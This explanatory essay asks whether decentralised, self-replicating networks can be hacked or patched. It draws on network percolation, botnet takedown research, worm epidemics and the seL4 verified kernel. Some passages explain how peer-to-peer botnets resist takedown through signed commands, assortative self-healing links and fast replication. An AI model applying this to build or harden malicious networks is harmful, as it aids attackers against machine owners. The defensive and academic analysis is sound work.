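# Can a Self-Replicating Network with No Single Point of Failure Be Hacked or Patched?

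## What it means to hack or patch a network with no single point of failure

A computer network has no single point of failure if it keeps working after losing any one component. Some of these networks are also self-replicating, meaning that each node (a machine or a running copy of the software) can make more nodes by copying software onto other computers or, in proposals for industry on the Moon, by building new machines. Because a network with both properties has no centre to seize and replaces what it loses, it may seem that nobody can break into the whole network or correct it.

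"Hacking" can mean gaining unauthorised control of a node (intrusion) or gaining control over what the network as a whole does (takeover). A patch is any change to the software that nodes run, whoever makes it. An intruder who replaces a node's code has therefore both hacked and patched it, and so has a defender who disarms a criminal network by sending it new code. A defence that blocks an intruder's code also blocks repairs from anyone the nodes cannot authenticate, including a builder who has lost the key.

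### Centralised, decentralised and distributed

In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, looked for a way to keep several hundred communication stations in contact after an enemy attack. In a centralised network, every station connects through one hub, so destroying the hub cuts them all off from one another. A decentralised network joins several of these hub-based networks into a larger one, perhaps with a spare link. It does not always depend on one point, but losing a few hubs still breaks it. A distributed network is a mesh in which each station has links to several neighbours, so messages can be routed around damaged parts of the network.

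Baran scored a network by the share of its stations that survived an attack and could still reach the largest surviving group, so smaller groups that were cut off counted as lost. He simulated attacks on a grid of 18 by 18 stations, varying the number of links and the chance of destroying each station. With about three times the minimum number of links needed to join all the stations, the network withstood very heavy attacks, losing almost no stations beyond those destroyed. Past a certain level of attack, however, it deteriorated fast.

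Splitting a mesh in two would also take many weapons. Baran estimated that an attacker would need 288 weapons, each with an even chance of severing a link, to have a better than 90 per cent chance of severing 32 links and splitting the network. At nine weapons per link, each link survives with probability 0.5^9, about 0.2 per cent, so the chance of severing all 32 is (1 − 0.5^9)^32, or about 94 per cent.

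Baran's score doesn't measure who controls the surviving stations. An enemy who left every station standing and sent his own orders through them would have done no damage by this score.

### Three senses of decentralisation

Later writers mostly say "decentralised" where Baran said "distributed", and some swap the two words. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum (a blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in agreement), tried to clear this up. His February 2017 essay, which FEE reprinted as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, distinguishes three kinds of decentralisation. Architectural decentralisation is about how many computers make up the system and how many of them it can lose at once and keep working. Political decentralisation is about how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. Logical decentralisation is about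 whether the system behaves as one object or as a swarm. Buterin's rough test for this is to cut the system in half, users included, and see whether both halves carry on as independent units.

Three kinds of network come out differently:

- Bitcoin, a digital currency on a blockchain, has many machines and no party in charge, but it behaves as one object, because the nodes have to agree on one ledger and two severed halves would end up with two.
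- A peer-to-peer botnet, a network of infected computers that pass commands to one another instead of fetching them from a central server, has many machines, usually one operator in charge, and halves that both keep running.
- A fleet of AI agents (programs in which an AI model carries out tasks over many steps) that one company hosts may have many machines and separable halves, and has one party in charge.

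Buterin calls his own placements rough and debatable, and only the Bitcoin line follows directly from what he wrote about blockchains. The evidence for botnets comes from *SoK*, a 2013 study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues of the peer-to-peer botnets then active. Several of these botnets used central servers, for instance to collect stolen data, but shutting them down usually achieved little because the operator could direct the infected machines to new servers through the peer-to-peer layer.

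CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications, is an older system that resembles the agent fleet. DSHR's Blog (2017) applied Buterin's questions to it and found it decentralised in architecture and logic but centralised politically, because the archive owns all the nodes. Persuading the owner might therefore affect the network far more than destroying one machine, which would do very little.

### Points of control and common-mode flaws

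A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole network. A point of control is a component, key or person that can change what many nodes do. An accident at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center showed that a network can have a point of control without having a single point of failure.

Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe programs that spread over idle machines on a local network of more than 100 computers. Each running copy kept a list of the others. When one stopped responding, the rest found another idle machine and loaded the program onto it. One night the two researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. If anyone restarted a machine's normal idle program, the worm soon took over the machine and crashed it again. Unplugging any one machine would not have helped, because other copies were still running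 somewhere in a large building where some rooms were locked. But Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this beforehand and had built in a way to stop the worm. They sent one special packet over the network, and every copy stopped.

A common-mode flaw is a weakness that many nodes share because they run the same design or code. In the FEE reprint, Buterin gives the example of an aircraft whose four engines all came from one factory, where a rogue employee put the same fault into each. The blockchain equivalent is a bug in client software that every node runs. Buterin also worries about a corrupted development team and a hardware maker bribed or coerced into adding a hidden off switch. Those two are points of control because a particular party can use them on purpose, whereas anyone who finds a bug in shared code can exploit it.

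Replication copies a program's faults along with the rest of it, and errors in copying can introduce worse ones. Shoch and Hupp suspected that their runaway worm began when one program was corrupted on its way between machines. They thought the damaged program could no longer start properly, so it crashed each computer it reached and went on looking for more.

### Digital signatures

In many networks the most important point of control is a secret number called a signing key. Its holder uses it to create digital signatures, which anyone can check with a matching public verification key. To sign a message, the holder computes a short digest of it, h, and combines the digest with the signing key. In the widely used RSA scheme the signature is, in outline, s = h^d mod n, where d is secret and n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows n and a public number e can check that s^e mod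 n equals h. Changing the message changes the digest, so the check fails. Working out d from the public numbers is as hard as factoring n, which no known method can do on existing computers when n is large and well chosen. A designer who puts the verification key into the software can therefore make every node, including every new copy, ignore commands that fail the check. Nugache, an early peer-to-peer botnet, did this with a 4096-bit RSA key, according to Rossow and colleagues.

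A valid signature shows only that someone used the signing key, not who has the key today or whether the command is sensible. A person who already controls the node can delete the signature check.

Signing commands is also much easier than vetting members. Rossow and colleagues point out that peers in these botnets cannot authenticate each other, because doing so securely would involve a central trusted authority, which conflicts with a self-organising network. As a result, anybody who learns the protocol can join and pass messages along, but only the holder of the signing key can give orders.

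### Four things an adversary may achieve

"Hacking" a network can have different results. Rossow and colleagues separate attacks on a botnet's structure from command injection, which makes infected machines obey someone else's orders. The structural attacks include partitioning, which splits the botnet into unusable pieces, and sinkholing, which redirects infected machines to a machine that defenders run. The table below adds destruction and software changes. "Owner" means whoever administers the nodes or holds the signing key; Bitcoin as a whole has no owner in this sense. A participant runs one or more nodes. An outsider is neither an owner nor a participant, but can often become a participant by joining.

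| Outcome | Owner | Participant | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy nodes: they stop running | Switches machines off or sends a stop command | Switches off its own nodes | Seizes, wrecks or disinfects machines |
| Isolate nodes: they run, but without contact with each other or their operator | Closes links between them | Spreads false contact details for other nodes | Blocks traffic between nodes |
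| Command nodes: they follow instructions using the software they already have | Signs a command | Relays or withholds commands; needs the key, or a flaw in the check, to issue one | Needs the key, or a flaw in the check |
| Change the nodes' software | Signs and sends out a patch | Alters its own copy and invites others to follow, which may produce a fork (a split between old rules and new) | Breaks into nodes one at a time, or exploits a common-mode flaw |

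Criminals appear in the owner column too, and they patch: version four of the Sality botnet closed a critical hole that version three had.

Splitting a self-replicating network can cause it to multiply. Shoch and Hupp considered a worm with two copies at opposite ends of a cable. If someone disconnects the middle, each copy detects the other as failed and starts a replacement. When the connection is restored, there are two worms instead of one.

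Someone who can command all the nodes can usually shut them down, as the packet at Xerox did. Being able to shut nodes down does not mean being able to command them, so evidence that a network resists destruction is not evidence that it resists takeover. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space*, an entry in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, says that designers typically build distributed systems to tolerate the failure of 30 to 50 per cent of their nodes. It also cites a 2017 finding by Troncoso and colleagues that naive decentralisation may multiply the ways in for an attacker.

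A NASA study group saw this possibility in 1980, when it planned a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) lists open questions about subversion. Someone might inject spurious signals, send in foreign machines or introduce software "viruses", and the group asked how the factory could tell friendly machines from unfriendly ones. In an appendix, W. E. Bradley imagined a mobile robot from such a factory with an aberrant program. It enters a healthy workshop, uses the tools and materials there to build more robots of its own type, and loads its program into them. This attack depends on the workshop staying in good order.

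### The argument in four premises

The case that a self-replicating network with no single point of failure cannot be hacked or patched runs as follows.

1. Removal. No small set of nodes matters to the whole, and the network replaces the nodes it loses. Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, gave an early version without the replication. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, observed that governments are good at cutting the heads off centrally controlled networks such as the file-sharing service Napster, whereas the peer-to-peer networks Gnutella and Tor seemed to be holding their own. Writers on nanotechnology supplied the replication. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who wrote in 1986 that dangerous replicators could be "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop".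 Drexler added a condition that people tend to drop: he meant a world that had made no preparation.

2. Intrusion. Breaking into nodes one by one does not scale. If each node has few exploitable flaws and costs an attacker an amount c to enter, then N nodes cost N × c. An attacker who captures ten nodes a day from a network that adds twenty falls further behind every day. Buterin makes a parallel point about coercion in the FEE reprint: when ten people share control of a $50 million stake, an attacker has to threaten ten people, and all at the same time.

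3. Membership. Nobody can take the network over by joining it. In a botnet with signed commands a newcomer can relay messages but cannot sign any. Bitcoin relies on computing power instead. A correspondent objected to Nakamoto that criminals routinely control 100,000 hijacked machines or more, and Nakamoto replied with a more exact condition: the honest participants together need more computing power than any single attacker.

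4. Patching. Nodes accept only changes that an outsider cannot authorise. A botnet may enforce this with a signature check. In Bitcoin the people who run the nodes decide for themselves which upgrades to install, so an outsider would have to persuade them. Bradley's appendix to *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* suggests yet another mechanism, in which replicas compare their programs. If two differ, the machines consult a third or fourth copy and correct the error, so an unauthorised change to a single copy would not last.

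Therefore, the argument concludes, nobody can hack the network or patch it.

The argument is meant to rule out each way of hacking or patching the network. The removal premise is meant to rule out destroying the network or breaking it into useless pieces, the intrusion premise to rule out seizing it from outside, and the membership premise to rule out seizing it from within. The patching premise is meant to close the network's own channel for commands and updates. The conclusion needs all four premises because one open route is enough for an attacker or for someone trying to make a repair. Baran's results bear only on the removal premise.

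The conclusion is also broader than the patching premise, which concerns only outsiders. NASA's catalogue entry for *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes the lunar factory as a plant that could duplicate itself and was to be "remotely controlled" and "reprogrammable". All four premises could be true of such a factory even if its owner could still patch it.

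## Removing nodes faster than they are replaced

Whether a network survives the removal of nodes depends on how it is wired and how it replaces the nodes it loses, and it can be strong in one respect without the other. Baran's mesh held together under heavy attack but didn't replace lost nodes, while the worm at Xerox kept finding new machines for lost copies. A network that doesn't replicate shows most clearly how much damage the wiring alone can take.

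### Losing nodes at random

The theory comes from the study of percolation, which *Network resilience* (2020), a review of the field, explains using pebbles dropped at random onto a large grid. The pebbles form small clumps at first, but at a critical density the clumps join into a cluster that spans the grid. Removing nodes from a network is the same process in reverse. Below a critical fraction of losses, a large share of the surviving nodes stay in one connected cluster, called the giant component. Above that fraction, only small fragments remain.

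Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), derived the critical fraction for any network whose nodes link up at random. Suppose that we follow a link to the node at its end. If that node has no other link, the path stops there. A giant component can exist only if the node at the end of a link has, on average, at least one more link, which makes two in total. Nodes with many links sit at the end of more links, so we reach them more often than a random draw of nodes would suggest. The average number of links at a node reached in this way is

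κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of links per node and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared number. The network holds together while κ is above 2.

Now remove a random fraction f of the nodes. A node at the end of a link had κ − 1 onward links on average, and each of them still leads to a working node with probability 1 − f. The giant component disappears when the expected number of working onward links falls to one:

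(κ − 1)(1 − f) = 1, so f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

In a random graph, every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link, so the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean is 4 links, then ⟨k²⟩ = 4² + 4 = 20, κ = 20/4 = 5, and f = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. An attacker who picks nodes at random has to remove 75 per cent of them.

The network weakens well before that point. In a random graph with a mean of c links per node, the share S of nodes in the giant component satisfies S = 1 − e^(−cS). Removing half the nodes of the example leaves a random graph with a mean of 2 links, and about 80 per cent of the surviving nodes are still in the giant component. Removing 70 per cent lowers the mean to 1.2 and the share to about 31 per cent.

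Networks whose links are spread very unevenly have far higher thresholds. Cohen and his co-authors considered networks where the share of nodes with k links falls off as k^(−α), so most nodes have a few links and a handful of hubs have very many. Hubs count heavily in ⟨k²⟩, which makes κ large. With α at about 2.5, their value for the Internet, κ grows roughly as the cube root of the number of nodes. For a million nodes, κ is about 100 and the critical fraction is about 99 per cent.

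*Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* disputes the Internet figure. When the calculation accounts for nodes that failures leave with no links, the Internet comes out less resilient than Cohen and his colleagues suggested. The paper's more basic point is that a static calculation reveals little about failures over time, because people repair the Internet as it breaks.

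A threshold of 99 per cent can also mislead because it measures only whether the remaining nodes can pass messages to each other, not how much they can do. A botnet that has lost 95 per cent of its machines may still be well connected but too small to flood anyone's servers.

### Going for the hubs

Defenders and attackers rarely choose nodes at random. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared random losses with an attack that removes the best-connected nodes first. Both simulated networks had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was a random graph, and the other was scale-free, meaning that its link counts followed a power law of the kind just described. The scale-free network had grown node by node, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links.

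Removing a random 5 per cent of the nodes from the scale-free network left the average path length between nodes unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled it. In the random graph, the choice of nodes made little difference because all of them had roughly the same number of links. The paper illustrates the contrast with two smaller networks of 130 nodes each. The five best-connected nodes and their direct neighbours make up more than 60 per cent of the scale-free network, compared with 27 per cent of the random one.

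According to the preprint, the random graph falls apart after losing about 28 per cent of its nodes, even when the losses are random, but that figure looks wrong. Removing 28 per cent at random would leave a mean of 2.88 links, and the equation for S then puts about 93 per cent of the survivors in a single cluster. *Nature*, which had published the paper, printed an *Erratum* (2001) the following January. The ranking of the two kinds of damage doesn't depend on the 28 per cent figure. *Network robustness and fragility*, which solves the percolation problem by a separate method, also finds that networks with power-law link counts resist random losses but are relatively fragile when the hubs are removed first.

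*Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, reports what share of nodes a targeted attack had to remove to break up two real networks. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after losing its best-connected 3 per cent, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after losing its best-connected 6.7 per cent.

Such small percentages do so much damage because the best-connected nodes hold a disproportionate share of the links. According to the review, if the power law has exponent α, removing the best-connected fraction f of the nodes cuts a fraction f^((2−α)/(1−α)) of the links that the other nodes rely on. With α = 2.5, this fraction is f^(1/3), so removing the top 1 per cent of nodes cuts about 22 per cent of the links, and removing the top 3 per cent cuts about 31 per cent.

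But three per cent of a million-node botnet is still 30,000 computers, probably in dozens of countries. The most connected few per cent also include nodes with few links, so an attacker can't stop after removing a few major hubs. The review cites a study in which the web stayed connected even without any page that had more than five links.

### Whether the real Internet has critical hubs

People who build networks disputed the claim that the Internet depends on a few hubs. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, studied Abilene, the backbone of a US academic network, whose operators published exact specifications of every router and link. Its core routers, in 11 cities, were connected by a sparse mesh of fast long-distance links, and none had many links. Routers with many links were found only at the edge, where they gathered traffic from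 local users.

A router can process only so many packets a second, so it can serve many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so operators combine traffic near the edge of the network and carry it across the country on a few of them. Losing a well-connected router at the edge therefore cuts off its own users and hardly anyone else.

To show that link counts alone don't determine how well a network withstands the loss of nodes, Doyle and his co-authors drew several small networks with the same link counts but different arrangements. One had its hubs in the middle, and another followed the design of Abilene. The Abilene-like network could carry about 576 gigabits per second, but the hub-based one could carry only about 4.9 because its hubs were bottlenecks. The researchers then deleted routers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss did the most damage.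 Even after heavy damage, the Abilene-like network carried more traffic than the intact hub-based one.

This doesn't quite refute the 3 per cent result, because Albert and his colleagues used a map of whole domains, each a network under one administration, whereas Doyle's group was writing about individual routers. But nobody can remove a large Internet provider like a node from a graph, since the provider is itself a network of many machines. The map of domains is therefore a poor guide to how many machines an attacker would have to destroy. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* traces much of the confusion to researchers who took ambiguous measurements of the Internet at face value.

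Doyle and his co-authors locate the Internet's real weakness in components that "fail on", which means that they keep running under someone else's control. The paper's examples include worms and viruses. The Internet's protocols cope badly with such components but well with those that "fail off", or vanish, so the network is hard to destroy but comparatively easy to abuse.

### Botnets that heal

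How nodes are wired together also matters for dismantling peer-to-peer botnets. Early studies treated a botnet as a random or scale-free graph and recommended taking out the best-connected machines. Yen and Reiter (2012), in *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies*, argued that these studies had left out which nodes link to which. Networks that grow over time tend to be assortative, meaning that nodes link mostly to others with a similar number of links. Assortativity is measured by the correlation between the link counts of connected nodes, which is zero in a random graph.

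Yen and Reiter simulated networks of 5,000 nodes that exchanged contacts as the Waledac botnet did, and found an average correlation of 0.39, which is higher than in social networks. In a day of traffic from 13 machines infected with another botnet, Storm, the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Yen and Reiter acknowledge that the Storm figures are weak evidence, because all 13 machines were on one local network and may have communicated with each other more than usual.

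They then built scale-free networks with different degrees of assortativity and removed up to 10 per cent of the nodes. Removing the best-connected nodes always did more damage than random removal, but the damage was smaller when the network was moderately assortative. The hubs in such a network are mostly each other's neighbours, so removing them takes out one dense region and disconnects few nodes elsewhere. When assortativity was very high (above about 0.6), this protection shrank because few hubs were left to connect the different regions. None of the plotted attacks reduced the largest cluster below 80 per cent of the nodes.

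The most damaging attack on communication targeted nodes with many links whose neighbours had few links to one another. Without these bridges, traffic between the neighbours has to take a longer route. Finding the bridges requires knowing which nodes their neighbours communicate with, which usually means several network operators have to cooperate. But the attack worked nearly as well with partial information. When Yen and Reiter split a highly assortative network into 200 parts and chose targets separately within each, the largest cluster was only 5 per cent bigger than with a full view.

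Real botnets also repair their links. In Yen and Reiter's simulations, every node that lost a neighbour could connect to another node a few steps away. After a random loss of 2 per cent of the nodes, some networks ended up with shorter paths than before. Removing the bridges was the hardest attack to recover from. A builder can also plan for attacks by growing a network with this kind of correlation and many interlocking loops, the type of structure that best withstands targeted attack. *Onion-like networks are both robust and resilient* (Hayashi and Uchiyama, 2018) describes a way to do this.

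Early takedown studies were therefore probably too optimistic. But all of these results are about links, and a botnet that heals by reconnecting its remaining machines is still smaller than it was.

### When the network makes new nodes

Replication changes the arithmetic, and the simplest way to describe it comes from epidemiology. Call any machine that could run a copy of the software a host, and suppose that there are N of them. At a given time I of them are nodes. Each node makes β new copies a day as long as almost every host it tries is free. As the network fills up, more of its attempts land on hosts that already run a copy, so only a share 1 − I/N succeed. Defenders clean a fraction δ of the nodes each day, and a cleaned host can catch the software again. The number of nodes then changes at the rate

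dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − δI.

The network stops growing when gains equal losses. Setting the right-hand side to zero and dividing by I gives β(1 − I/N) = δ, and so

I = N(1 − δ/β).

If δ is greater than β, the only steady state is zero and the network dies out. If β is greater, the network settles at a level above zero and stays there as long as neither rate changes.

Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 per day, with 100,000 hosts. On average, each node makes a new copy every two days when almost all hosts are unoccupied, and survives for ten days. The network settles at 80 per cent of the hosts, or 80,000 nodes. At that size, defenders clean 8,000 machines a day and the network takes over the same number.

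A single big operation doesn't help for long. If defenders removed 90 per cent of the nodes overnight, 8,000 would remain, surrounded by free hosts, and the network would grow back to 72,000 nodes in about 11 days. Percolation is little help to the defenders here, because a surviving fragment can copy itself to free hosts without contacting the other fragments.

To win by cleaning alone, the defenders would have to clean machines at a rate of more than half the network per day (δ above 0.5), so that the average node lasted less than two days. They would have to maintain that rate until no nodes were left.

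### Immunising the hosts

Now suppose that owners make a share v of the hosts immune, for instance by installing a patch that closes the flaw through which the software gets in. Copies sent to immune hosts are wasted. The equation becomes

dI/dt = βI(1 − v − I/N) − δI.

A small number of nodes can grow only if β(1 − v) is greater than δ, so the network dies out once v reaches 1 − δ/β, which is again 80 per cent in the example. The two figures agree because a node that survives ten days and tries to copy itself every two days makes five attempts, and it exactly replaces itself when one of them finds a free host. The other four attempts reach hosts that already run the software in the steady state, or that have the patch under immunisation.

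The table gives the long-run size of the network for β = 0.5 and various efforts by the defenders.

| Share of nodes cleaned per day | Share of hosts immune | Share of hosts running a copy in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 20% | 60% | 0% |

Cleaning machines without patching them fails because each cleaned machine can be infected again, and a smaller network with more free hosts around it grows faster. If the defenders clean the same 10 per cent a day but also patch each machine they clean, the network uses up the remaining free hosts. It then has no way to replace its losses and halves about once a week until it dies out, instead of persisting at 80,000 nodes. This assumes that no new vulnerable hosts appear in the meantime.

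The argument in four premises doesn't account for this route. Its patching premise is that the network's nodes refuse changes from outsiders, but this patch goes onto machines that the network doesn't control yet. Their owners can install it without the signing key or anyone's permission. A network whose own nodes can't be patched can still run out of nodes because it can't spread to the patched machines around it.

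Immunising a machine with a patch doesn't usually remove a copy of the worm that is already running, so infected machines need cleaning too. A patch also closes only one way in, so a worm that can choose a new attack for each host would not run out of hosts as easily.

The equation also assumes that every node can reach every host equally well, which describes a worm that tries random Internet addresses fairly well but software that spreads through contact lists poorly. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* reports a result by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani for the second case. In a random network, an infection must exceed some minimum spreading rate to persist, but in a very large scale-free network any rate above zero is enough. In the usual approximation, the minimum ratio of the spreading rate along each link to the cleaning rate is 1/κ, where κ is the same as in the percolation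 formula. Hubs make κ very large. Patching hosts at random barely lowers κ, but patching the best-connected hosts first lowers it quickly, so a defender should immunise the same hubs that an attacker would destroy.

### Code Red, Slammer and Conficker

Three well-measured worms show the two rates in practice. All three exploited flaws in Microsoft software for which Microsoft had already released a patch.

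Code Red attacked web servers. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Claffy, 2002) counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Slammer attacked database servers on 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. The paper gives its early doubling time as 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red.

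Early in an outbreak, nearly every host is still uninfected and nobody has cleaned any machines, so the network grows at a rate close to β, which is roughly ln 2 divided by the doubling time. To stop Code Red by cleaning alone, defenders would have had to clean the average machine within 53 minutes of infection, and for Slammer within 12 seconds. No team of people can clean machines that fast, so the removal premise is right about worms in their first hours.

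Speed also makes immunisation harder than the example with 80 per cent suggests. At Code Red's pace, β is about 27 a day. If defenders clean 10 per cent of infected machines each day, the share of hosts that must be immune is 1 − 0.1/27, or about 99.6 per cent. Code Red's patch had been out for a month and Slammer's for six months when the worms appeared, and neither was close to that coverage. Partial patching still protects the machines that have the patch and shrinks the network by the same number of hosts, but it can't stop a fast worm from reaching most of the remaining vulnerable hosts.

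Factors other than node removal did most to slow the two worms. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of the month. Slammer stayed only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it, but an unpatched machine on an open connection was soon reinfected. Network operators blocked the type of traffic that carried the worm, which reduced β without disinfecting any machines and gave owners time to restart and patch them.

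Conficker appeared in November 2008. Defenders cut it off from its operators by sinkholing, and the operators abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records to measure how fast people cleaned up their machines. Six years on, nearly a million were still infected. Several countries had set up national centres to help users clean their computers, but the paper found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast infections declined. Differences between countries had more to do with their level of technological development and their use of unlicensed software. People seemed to clean up infected machines even more slowly than they replaced machines running Windows XP.

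In 2019 the journalist Mark Bowden, writing in the *New York Times*, put the number at about 500,000. If the two counts are comparable, which is doubtful because methods of counting infected machines differ, the network took four or five years to halve, a net loss of about 0.04 per cent a day. This rate includes gains as well as losses, since Conficker could still spread to unpatched machines, so it is not the same as δ. But it is far below the 10 per cent a day in the worked example, even though nobody was defending the network.

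Conficker infections probably persisted for years more because of how people maintained their computers than because of the worm itself. Attentive owners patched early, leaving the infections on machines that nobody looked after. This is the worst case for removal, because the last nodes are on the machines that are hardest to reach. However, the remaining nodes were much less dangerous than their number suggests, because nobody could give them orders.

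### What replication runs on

A network can't replicate faster than its surroundings allow. The most obvious limit is N, the number of machines that have the right flaw or the right owner and enough memory and processing power to run a copy. Slammer had infected nearly all of its potential hosts after ten minutes, so spreading faster would not have made it much bigger. Software that needs rare or expensive hardware has a smaller N from the start.

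Bandwidth limits β because copies of replicating software compete for the same network capacity. Slammer's growth followed the exponential curve for only about three minutes. By then its copies were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and parts of the Internet had no capacity left to carry more, so growth slowed while there were still hosts to infect. In the hub-based network that Doyle and his colleagues drew, a few overloaded routers similarly limited the traffic of everything behind them.

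Copies also need hardware and electricity, which somebody has to pay for. In a parasitic network, the host machine's owner usually pays and can switch the machine off. A network with its own machines and power supply doesn't have this weakness, but it has to obtain both.

These limits cap the network's size and speed but do not drive it to extinction. In the worked example, the network fills 80 per cent of a finite pool and stays there. Removal still depends on the ratio of the two rates, and physical limits help mainly when they slow replication. Machines that build machines are the clearest case. If a lunar factory like the one in NASA's study needed a year to build a copy of itself, β would be about one a year. Defenders would then need to shut down the average factory less than a year after it started work, which is a far easier deadline than Slammer's 12 seconds if they can find and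 reach the factories.

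## Breaking into hardened machines, singly and all at once

According to the intrusion premise, breaking into N nodes takes N × c effort, where c is the effort needed to break into one. On this view, a designer can keep intruders out either by raising c or by adding nodes. Engineers raise c by hardening each node, which means removing as many exploitable flaws as they can and turning off whatever the node doesn't need. Hardening can help a great deal, but adding nodes helps much less, because the formula holds only if an attacker has to start afresh at each one.

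### What the seL4 developers proved

The kernel of an operating system controls the hardware and decides which programs may use which parts of memory, so an intruder who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. seL4 is a very small kernel whose developers proved mathematically that it meets its specification. A computer checked every step of the proof.

The central theorem is functional correctness. The developers wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond in every situation, and proved that the code, written in the programming language C, behaves only in ways that the specification allows. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, describes the security theorems they built on this proof. Each starts from a policy that lists which components of a system may read, change or send messages to which others. Authority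 confinement means that no component ever gains more rights than the policy gives it. Integrity means that no component can change data unless the policy allows it, whatever requests it makes to the kernel. Confidentiality means the same for learning another component's secrets. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, also report a proof that the binary code, which the processor runs, matches the C code.

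This took a lot of work for a small program. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reported that it had verified 7,500 of the program's 8,700 lines of C with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 for each verified line. Design, programming and proof took about 25 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of code would take nearly 2,900 person-years, and a desktop operating system has many millions. Later proofs should take less work, because the 25 person-years include research that nobody has to repeat, but most software on most machines will remain unverified for a long time.

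### The helicopter trials

The developers address this problem by verifying the isolation between programs and leaving most of the programs as they are. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested this approach in a programme called HACMS. In 2013 its red team (professional testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to the seL4 team's article, the testers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

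Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer on top of seL4. They left the camera software on an ordinary copy of Linux, which they expected to have flaws, and ran it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could reach the rest of the system only through a narrow channel. New components handled communication and cryptography, and only commands that passed an authentication check could reach the computer that flies the aircraft.

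In February 2017 the red team attacked again, this time in mid-flight. The testers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full administrator rights over the camera's virtual machine. Someone had also plugged in a USB stick carrying their virus during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the flight. DARPA was confident enough to have two test pilots on board. On the smaller quadcopter used in the same programme, hackers might still interrupt the cameras over an unprotected Wi-Fi link but could not reach the flight controls, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

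These testers started inside the machine and had its plans, which is a much harder test than most systems ever face. That makes their failure to break in more informative, though a red team's failure proves little by itself because another team might have succeeded. The rebuilt helicopter still had plenty of flaws, but they were in places where exploiting them did an attacker little good.

### What the proofs leave out

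seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where faults could still be. The proofs take for granted that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (for the ARM version) are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. Devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, must be absent or behave themselves. The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing channels, in which a program works out a secret from how long some operation takes.

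A proof also can't show that the specification meets its users' needs, or that an engineer chose a sensible access policy. If the policy lets the camera software write to the flight controls, seL4 will allow it. The helicopter's designers excluded radio jamming and attacks that flood the radio link with traffic, and assumed that nobody could guess the cryptographic key. Someone who stole the key could send orders, and every verified component would process them as specified.

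A self-replicating network meets these assumptions less easily than a helicopter does. Every new node has to start up on hardware that its builders may never have seen, so each replication depends on the part of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. Software that spreads to other people's computers is even harder to protect, because it usually runs on top of the owner's operating system, and whoever controls that system can read or change everything running on it. The strongest hardening is therefore available mainly to networks that run on their own machines.

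### A thousand nodes and one flaw

Suppose a network has 1,000 nodes, each with a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, as when some owners happen to choose weak passwords, the attacker can break into about 10 nodes. The chance of being able to break into more than 20 is below 0.2 per cent, and the chance for all 1,000 is 0.01^1000, or 10^−2000.

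Now suppose that every node runs the same program and the 1 per cent is the chance that this program has a usable flaw. Then there is a 99 per cent chance that no node falls and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of fallen nodes is 10 in both cases, despite this difference.

Which network is safer depends on how many nodes the attacker needs. An attacker who needs a majority has practically no chance against nodes with independent flaws and a 1 per cent chance against nodes that share a program. If one node is enough, perhaps because every node stores the same password, the attacker succeeds 99.996 per cent of the time against nodes with independent flaws.

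Designers often compromise by running several different programs that do the same job. The table shows the result for four programs, each running on 250 nodes and having a 1 per cent chance of a usable flaw. In the last row, a tenth of that risk is assumed to come from flaws common to all four.

| Network of 1,000 nodes | Chance that at least one node falls | Chance that all nodes fall |
|---|---|---|
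| Independent flaws on every node | 99.996% | practically zero |
| One program everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Four programs, independent flaws | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
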